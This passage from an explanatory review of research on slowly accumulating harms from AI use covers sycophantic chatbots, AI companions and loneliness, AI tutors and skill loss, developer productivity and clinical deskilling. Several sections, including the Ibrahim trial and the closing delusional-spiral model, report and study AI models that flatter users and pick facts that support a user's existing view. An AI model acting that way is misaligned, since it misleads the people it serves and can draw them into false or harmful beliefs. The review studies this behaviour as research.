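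The researchers also tested a version in which the evaluator received full information about the outcome, which would expose the cheaper dishwasher. That works when someone already has the information, but for many delayed harms nobody does. For example, a simulator built from cardiologists' writings in 1985 would probably have wrongly shown heart patients living longer once flecainide had suppressed their extra beats.

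For a later rating from a real user to reveal a harm, the harm has to have happened by then, the user has to notice it, and the user has to connect it with the response. These requirements multiply. Suppose that half of the harm from some kind of advice has appeared when the company asks, that users notice 40% of it, and that they trace 20% of what they notice back to the chatbot. Then only

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04,

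or 4%, of the harmful responses would get a lower rating because of the harm. These figures are invented, but they show why a method that works for televisions may fail for a slow loss of confidence or skill. Waiting longer gives the harm more time to appear, but it also gives the user more time to forget the conversation and more other things to blame.

Reassurance probably fails the last requirement. Someone with OCD who rates a chatbot two days after it told them the door was locked may correctly remember feeling better. They will also have had new doubts, but they are likely to blame those on the OCD and may be grateful for the chatbot's help. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave high ratings for a similar reason, and a later survey would miss the harm for as long as they held those beliefs. The Cambridge-Somerville men still praised their counsellors thirty years later, so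 time alone does not correct a mistaken belief about what would have happened otherwise.

People's standards can also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging AI systems partly by whether people, looking back, endorse what happened to them, but it defines that endorsement by the preferences they hold at the end. If months of advice from a chatbot have taught someone to value independence less, they may approve of their growing dependence. People's values also change for good reasons, and the later rating can't show whether a change was harmful.

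Some people never give a later rating. A satisfaction survey of CAST's participants would have missed the patients the drugs had killed, and an AI company that surveys only its current users will miss those who left after a bad experience.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study to ask about regret, also illustrates what that question can miss. It randomly assigned people to discuss relationships for five days with one of three AI models. One used no personal information, one remembered earlier conversations, and one drew on a survey about the user. Among the 992 people who completed the study, those with a personalised model reported no more regret about what they had shared or decided than those without one. All three groups found their chatbot slightly more useful with each session.

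But in two of the groups, participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Only the group whose model used the survey showed no such decline for friends and experts. The researchers found the decline by asking the same questions before and after the five days, and a rating of the chatbot would not have revealed it. Since every participant talked to an AI model, the study can't show whether the conversations caused the decline.

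## What happens to people who use AI for advice or company over weeks?

Two other trials from 2026 lasted longer than the five-day trial of personalised chatbots. One gave some people no AI conversations, and the other paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it.

### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups each discussed personal matters with a different version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks, and the fourth had no conversations. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second AI step removed any flattery from its answers. The challenging version questioned the user's reasoning.

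Participants did not know which version they had. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreeing with the user could do real damage in these cases, so the trial was more likely to find harm than a study of everyday questions.

In session after session, people who used the sycophantic version felt better understood than those who used the other two. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the model kept no memory between sessions. But compared with the neutral group, they felt no better understood by other people and were no more willing to admit they might be wrong.

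They were also less satisfied with their real social contact, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

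Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI changed what people expected from each other. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers did not assign the gap at random, though, so someone already disappointed with their friends that month might have warmed to the chatbot. A separate experiment with 592 people gives the idea some support. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations).

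Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, which the researchers had listed before the trial but had not made one of their main tests. They corrected for the comparisons between groups within each hypothesis, but not for the study's many outcomes. One modest result could therefore be due to chance, and another trial should test social satisfaction as a main outcome.

A comparison with the fourth group, which used no AI, would show whether the sycophantic AI harmed social satisfaction, but the paper's main text reports no satisfaction result for that group. The researchers tracked satisfaction weekly, while the fourth group completed only the first and last surveys. The sycophantic AI may have made people less satisfied than they would otherwise have been, or talking a problem through with a neutral AI may have made people more satisfied while the sycophantic version had no effect.

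The choice of comparison also matters for the earlier experiments on disputes, which tested an agreeing AI against a disapproving one. In an additional study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim's team compared the sycophantic version with the neutral one after a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did.

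In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People chose after three exchanges, and the versions had no labels, so the result doesn't show what they would choose if they knew that one version agreed with everybody.

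### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied ordinary AI use by asking people to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

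Most participants were not looking for company. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. People in the longer group also reported meeting more people face to face (0.18) and having more social support (0.10). In daily surveys, the difference in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. Hours worked, mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

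The longer group was still less lonely two weeks after the break ended, by 0.16 standard deviations. This figure isn't evidence that the effect grew, because it comes from a different statistical model and includes only the 442 people who answered the last survey. The reason the difference lasted is unclear. People in the longer group said they were still using AI less than the others, which could explain it, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups.

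The written comments suggest how AI might displace human company. About 8% described asking other people for things they would have asked an AI, such as getting a recipe from a relative. Someone grading only ChatGPT's recipe would not know that it had replaced a phone call to that relative. Fewer than half of the comments (42%) described improved social contact, while another 42% described little or no change and 9% described worse or mixed results.

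The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had stopped for and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. But if they had just been giving encouraging answers, we would expect their reported mood and well-being to have improved too. Anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week could not join, so the trial probably missed the people most attached to AI. The researchers had planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but switched to a model that used all of them. They say an analysis closer to the plan gave a result of similar size.

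Dropout is a more serious concern. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the one-day group had left the study, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, who stood to earn $80 for holding out. If both groups had kept people at the same rate, about 37 more people from the one-day group would have finished, making up 14% of that group's finishers. For their absence to create the whole effect, those 37 would have had to end up less lonely than the people who stayed by about

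0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations.

That is a large gap, so dropout probably doesn't explain everything, but it could easily explain part of such a small effect.

If AI takes the place of human company, people who used it for more hours a day should have gained more from stopping, but they did not. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the data. An OpenAI research grant helped pay the participants, though the researchers say the company had no part in designing or analysing the study.

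### People who turn to chatbots for company

Evidence about people who use AI for company comes mainly from surveys. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, including AI friends and romantic partners (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*). About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and they scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than people who used chatbots just as intensively for other reasons. But more intensive users tended to score higher, whatever their reason.

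People who said they used chatbots mainly for companionship differed in well-being from other users, and the gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. This pattern disappeared when the researchers instead identified companionship use from how people described their chatbots.

People with fewer close friends were more likely to use a chatbot for companionship, and having few friends is associated with lower well-being regardless of chatbot use. A one-time survey can't show whether the chatbot made anyone unhappier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be the ones who seek out AI companions. Readers could easily miss this explanation if they saw only the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

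The same group went back to Character.AI users after about a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, had answers from 1,182 people in the first survey, but only 439 in the second. How intensively someone used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their well-being a year later. The paper reports an indirect link instead. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, people who used chatbots heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the last two links gives

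−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations,

which is very small. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once. The chain could just as well run backwards, with unhappy people seeing less of their friends and filling the time with a chatbot.

More frequent surveys can at least show which change tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots socially more by the next, four months later. People who had started using chatbots socially more also tended to feel more isolated by the following survey.

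That second finding depended on a single question about feeling isolated. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict feeling less connected. The broader measure may change too slowly to show a harm within four months, or the single question may pick up passing moods. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the researchers also asked about events such as break-ups and house moves, which could have affected both chatbot use and loneliness. They could not ask about every such influence, and only 979 people answered all four surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

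*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined interviews with Reddit posts and did not assign anyone to use a companion. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the research covered two years and found that companions gave comfort at first but could later draw people away from human relationships. The study has the same problem as the surveys, because people who start using an AI companion may already be heading into a bad period.

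### Trials that found no harm

Harm is harder to find when researchers assign companion use at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to it, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. These differences had no significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

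Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did end up worse off. This finding attracted a lot of attention, but the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for people who became lonelier during the month and used the chatbot more as a result. The average participant used it for only about five minutes a day. On average, people were also less lonely after the four weeks than before, but this is little evidence about the chatbot's effect because the trial had no comparison group without one.

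*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games as a control, for 21 days. Replika had no overall effect on people's social lives.

Other studies have found benefits. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured loneliness before and after daily chatbot sessions for a week. Loneliness fell after every session, and on most days it was lower afterwards than in a control group. It declined gradually over the week in both groups, so the evidence is much better for short-term relief than for lasting improvement. The researchers analysed only people who completed all seven days, which would leave out anyone who found the sessions unpleasant and stopped.

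PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which the group that used Replika was less lonely and less socially anxious than the control group after one, three and five months. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without it.

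A chatbot may still be worse than the human company it replaces. In a two-week trial cited in the review, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant. Metko, who summarised the trial for a neuroscience newsletter, concludes that AI may suit someone who needs an immediate lift, while human contact does more for loneliness over time. According to the review, the human pairs had an advantage because they had met briefly beforehand. Someone who is lonely at three in the morning may also have no one to text.

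The clearest benefits come from chatbots built for therapy. Researchers at Dartmouth trained one called Therabot on example dialogues written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Their trial (Psychiatric News, 2025) enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Therabot prompted 106 of them to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could continue for another four weeks without prompts. The others waited without access. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by a clinically significant amount, and that they used it on an average of 24 days in the first month.

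Pooled results from randomised trials suggest that mental health chatbots reduce symptoms of depression by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Results vary a good deal between trials, and some of the pooled estimates are consistent with no effect. Using a waiting list as the control group can also make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere. Even so, the measured benefits of therapy chatbots are about twice as large as the difference in social satisfaction in Ibrahim's trial, and about four times as large as the difference in loneliness at the end of Zhao's two weeks. These benefits were measured in people who were unwell and used a product designed to treat them, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant or companion affects everyone else.

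### How far the trials can be compared

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for three weeks | Sycophantic AI or neutral AI | Social satisfaction 0.20 standard deviations lower with sycophantic AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 for two weeks, then a follow-up | Fourteen days without AI or one | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower after the longer break |
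| Fang and colleagues | 981 for four weeks | Different ways of using a chatbot | No significant differences |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 for three weeks | Replika or word games | No overall effect |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can cheer up a lonely person for an evening, while two weeks without one can lead people to ring their friends. The trials also differ in how small an effect they could detect. To compare average scores, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs about

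*n* = 2 × 7.84 / *d*²

people per group. That is 392 people if *d* is 0.2, and 1,568 if it is 0.1. Adjusting for people's starting scores and surveying them repeatedly can reduce these numbers a lot, which is how Zhao's team could detect an effect of 0.1 with about 300 per group. With about 92 people per group and no such help, the Replika trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4. It is good evidence against a large effect in three weeks, but it could have missed a harm as big as the one Zhao's team found, or a benefit of the same size.

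Only Ibrahim's trial hid from participants which version they had, though they could still tell how agreeable it was. In the other trials, people knew whether they had a chatbot, had given one up or were playing word games. Someone who believes that AI is isolating may feel less lonely on a break from it, and someone who has waited weeks for a therapy app may feel better just because they finally got it. These influences are hard to avoid, but researchers could ask people beforehand what they expect and check whether the effect depends on their answers.

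None of the randomised trials in the table lasted longer than a month, and they don't show whether the effects would keep growing. In Ibrahim's trial, the shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then held steady, but in Zhao's, the difference in socialising was still widening when the break ended. The trials also involved different models. Ibrahim's team used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o with special instructions, while Zhao's participants gave up whatever assistants they were using in mid-2026.

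All of these studies relied on people's own reports of their feelings and social lives. Self-reports are a reasonable way to measure loneliness, which is a feeling, but less so for how much time people spent with others or how well those relationships were going. Neither Ibrahim's team nor Zhao's reports asking participants' friends or relatives, who might have noticed if a participant had stopped calling.

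## Can AI help improve today's work and weaken the user's skill?

Researchers can measure lost skill more easily than a neglected friendship, because they can test people instead of relying on self-reports. But they have to test people when they no longer have the AI's help. A pupil who solves an equation with ChatGPT open may understand equations or may have copied the answer, and the homework looks the same either way.

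Some people never learn a skill because AI does the part they needed to practise. Others lose a skill they already had because they rely on AI (deskilling). Researchers have much better evidence about learners than about experts.

### Practise with AI, then take it away

Researchers test for this harm by randomly assigning learners to practise with or without AI, then giving everyone the same test without it. The difference in practice scores between the groups measures how AI changed the work, and the difference in test scores measures how it changed the skill. Psychologists call these performance and learning, and have long known that one can rise while the other falls.

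Nearly everyone improves with practice, so someone who learns less with AI than they would have without it may still learn something and feel that the session went well.

People used to working with AI may do badly on a first test without it, partly because they have to change their methods. A second test some days later helps separate this temporary disruption from a lasting loss of skill.

### School mathematics in Turkey

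*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind. In autumn 2023, the researchers gave nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school one of two AI tutors or no AI. According to PsyPost, the students came from about fifty classes and had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, they practised problems and then took an exam without AI.

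Both tutors ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give students the answer. GPT Tutor had instructions to withhold the answer and help students find it themselves. Teachers also supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group.

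The students misjudged both results. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they hadn't. Someone relying on their opinions would have missed the harm from GPT Base and believed that GPT Tutor had helped.

GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but it more than doubled practice scores without improving exam scores. So it doesn't prove that hints solve the problem, although people often cite it that way. Hints also may not explain the whole difference between the tutors, because GPT-4 made many mistakes in mathematics and only GPT Tutor had the teachers' solutions. Each exam came right after practice, so the trial doesn't show how long the loss lasted.

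### Why do trials of AI tutors disagree?

Three large trials reported in 2026 seem to have conflicting results. The most encouraging, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. In half the classes, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of the four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, students worked through it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages, and direct solutions in only 2%.

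Scores in these classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Stronger students gained most. The reported trend implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for one who started one below. Google was testing its own product, though an outside organisation wrote and scored the tests. The trial also compared a whole package with ordinary teaching, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from Gemini and how much from working in pairs or from better-prepared lessons.

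The gains in Tennessee were much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Students who needed extra help with mathematics practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which withholds answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Most students hardly used the tutor. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

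The third trial found harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, with 2,379 students, either to add an AI tutor to their course websites or to teach without it. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, and recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the tutor, but this difference was not statistically significant.

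It is hard to see how the tutor itself could have done this, because only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If those students accounted for the entire fall in grades, each would have lost on average

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

enough to take a middling student almost to the bottom of the class. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a similar objection, and points out that only two instructors ended the term with the tool set to guide students instead of answering them directly. Having an official AI tool might have changed how instructors taught, or encouraged students to use other AI systems. With so few instructors, chance differences in their teaching and grading could also have contributed. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*,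 that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has held back the tool.

Much of the disagreement comes from how much students used the AI. In Sierra Leone it was part of the lesson, and classes averaged about 15 hours with it. The other two trials mainly show the effect of letting students choose whether to ask for help, and most of the time they didn't ask. Teachers may be able to change that by assigning the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Liu, in which teachers assigned problems on an AI practice website and half of 6,000 middle-school students did at least two a week. Those students scored higher at the end of the year, but that may just be because they were more motivated.

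How students are told to use AI can also affect how much they learn. In a Chilean experiment described in J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, emails that only recommended an AI tool did not improve exam results. Later emails explained how to use it as a tutor, for example by asking for practice questions, and raised final exam scores by 0.22 standard deviations. The later emails may also have reminded students to revise.

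*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested tools that instructors built for their own courses. Most of the tools made students attempt a problem before seeing an answer. Scores on exams designed to prevent AI use rose by 0.32 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.59). Instructors who build a tool may also put more thought into the rest of the course, which could explain part of the gain.

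AI can sometimes help students learn even when it doesn't withhold answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools, then took tests without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the first test, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so they overlooked the benefit. Some students had broken the rules during the first test, but excluding them still left a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them.

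| Trial | How students used AI | Difference from students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Practised problems with a chatbot that gave answers | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Practised problems with hints | Exam scores about the same |
| Google | Worked in pairs during lessons led by a teacher | Test scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
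| Oreopoulos and Low | Could ask for hints, but seldom did | Test scores 0.06 to 0.08 higher over a year |
| Liu and colleagues | Could use a course chatbot, but 85% never did | Final grades 0.37 lower in matching courses |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learned a new topic and wrote about it | Test scores 0.27 higher |

AI may do harm when it takes over the step people need to practise, which would fit both the Turkish and undergraduate results. GPT Base solved equations for students who were about to be tested on solving them. The undergraduates' AI could explain facts and ideas, but the students still had to remember them for the test. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the trials also differed in age group, subject and AI model.

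The risk may be greatest for homework, since students do it alone and it is mostly practice. ZURB, a design company, summarises a study of nearly 27,000 Chinese students aged 12 to 18. Among AI users, homework scores rose 18% and homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower than those of non-users. The students chose whether to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

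### Learning to code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 software developers a task that required an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 17 percentage points lower. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that this is a large difference, 0.74 standard deviations, and that the AI group did not finish the task significantly faster.

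Developers who handed the coding to the AI did worse on the quiz than those who stayed engaged, for instance by asking it to explain how the code worked. Because the developers chose how to use the AI, this doesn't show that encouraging others to stay engaged would improve their scores. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students, some with AI and some without. Those without AI took nearly twice as long on one task (11.4 minutes against 5.9), but did better on a quiz about the work, both immediately afterwards and later. At the later quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. This suggests that many students in the AI group had barely read the code they handed in, though it doesn't show that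 they were unable to write it themselves.

Using AI can also affect how hard people try when they no longer have it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites trials with 1,222 people in which those who had used AI later performed about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. One likely reason is reduced persistence, which the original paper names in its title, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. If people mainly give up sooner, they may still have the skill, and some encouragement or a few days without AI might restore their performance.

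### Feeling faster

Developers can misjudge whether AI saves them time, even though this should be easier to judge than how much they have learned, which students may find hard to tell. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but they estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

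The slowdown result is out of date because it reflects the tools of early 2025. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a new experiment that began in August 2025. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

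Those estimates are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or didn't submit the tasks where they expected it to help most. This is partly why researchers could no longer measure the speed-up properly.

METR has since tried other methods. In one analysis, it used an AI model to estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed to do their work without AI. The estimates suggested that they worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. By July 2026, Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old,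 and others at METR disagree with it.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them remain doubtful, even though the tools have improved. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents said AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They estimated a 1.3-fold increase for March 2025, although METR's trial from that period had measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of speed. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

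### Experienced doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for precancerous polyps called adenomas. AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started using such a system in late 2021, for some examinations but not others.

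The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. If AI caused the whole fall, about one in 17 patients examined without AI after its introduction had an adenoma that the doctor missed but would previously have found. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

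This is weaker evidence than the trials with students, because no comparable group of doctors carried on without AI over the same months. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for factors they hadn't recorded. Examinations in the second period were randomly assigned to use AI or not, but that doesn't make the comparison between the two periods, which suggests deskilling, any fairer.

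The fall happened within three months, which seems too fast for such experienced doctors to have forgotten how to recognise a polyp. They may have paid less attention when the AI was off. The researchers suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused, according to Scientific American. Poor attention may be easier to reverse than lost skill, but a missed polyp is just as bad for the patient either way. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

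To test the idea properly, researchers could randomly assign some centres to start using AI and others to wait, then compare how well doctors in both groups perform without it. Yuichi Mori, another of the researchers, says that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established way to prevent it.

### When is losing a skill a harm?

Most people who use a calculator cannot do long division as well as their grandparents could, but few are worse off for it. If AI is always available, testing people without it measures a situation that may never arise. On this view, what matters is how well the person and the AI do together.

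But skill still affects that joint result, because someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI system misses 10% of polyps, and a doctor finds 70% of polyps, including 70% of those the AI misses. Together they miss

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03,

or 3%. If relying on AI reduces the doctor's own rate to 50%, they miss 5% together. The loss of skill has done some harm, but the patients are still far better off than when the doctor worked alone and missed 30%.

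The same doctor now misses 50% of polyps whenever the AI is off. If that happens in a share *q* of examinations, the overall share of polyps missed is

0.05 × (1 − *q*) + 0.50 × *q*,

which is worse than the original 30% only if *q* is above about 56%. With these invented figures, deskilling could be real and serious while AI still helped patients overall. The example does flatter the AI, because polyps that a computer misses may also be hard for a doctor to see, and a doctor who trusts the AI may stop looking carefully when it highlights nothing.

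Whether the lost skill counts as a harm depends on what AI use is compared with. Patients may do better than they would have without AI, but worse than if doctors had used AI and also regularly practised without it. A hospital deciding how to use the system should consider both comparisons.

Students have more reason than professionals to protect their skills. Someone who has never learned algebra may be unable to tell when an AI's answer is wrong, which is one reason Bastani and colleagues give for caring about the loss of skill. Later lessons also build on earlier ones, so a student who skips the practice this year may struggle next year even with good help. A professional developer who needs a library only once may reasonably decide not to learn it. That choice would have made little sense in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, where the AI saved no significant time, but it could make sense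 with tools that save hours.

Researchers could add a second test to the usual design for people who will keep using AI. After practice, they would give everyone the AI, put errors into some of its answers, and count how many errors each group caught. A developer who did badly on the unaided quiz but still caught the errors would have lost little that the job requires.

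## Can tests before release predict harm that builds up over time?

Testing people for lost skills takes time and volunteers. AI companies want to find problems before release, and the cheapest way is to give the model test questions and grade its responses one at a time. Anderson and colleagues point out that these tests can miss harm that builds up gradually. Some newer tests therefore use long conversations, often with a simulated user. They find faults that don't show up in single responses, but there is little evidence that their scores predict what happens to real people.

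### How true statements can lead to a false belief

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show how a chatbot can mislead someone without saying anything false. They wanted to explain delusional spirals, in which people become dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with a chatbot. One of their examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family.

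The paper describes a simulated conversation about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but the user starts out undecided. Each of the 100 rounds has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, as a report of a severe allergic reaction would.
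3. The chatbot mentions one of the facts. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks a fact that supports the opinion the user just voiced, if it has one.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

The user is an ideal reasoner in that they never make a mistake in the fourth step, but they assume the chatbot is impartial.

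A misleading fact is 1.5 times as likely to come up if vaccines are dangerous than if they are safe (0.6/0.4), so hearing one multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and hearing an accurate fact divides those odds by 1.5. If the user has heard 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, the odds are 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1, which puts the user's confidence above the 99% at which the researchers call a spiral catastrophic. An impartial chatbot rarely causes this, because on average it mentions three accurate facts for every two misleading ones.

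Now suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it mentions a misleading fact if it has found at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When the user says they are safe, it mentions a misleading fact only if it has found nothing else, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. If *q* is the user's confidence in the false belief, the chance that the next fact misleads them is

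0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*.

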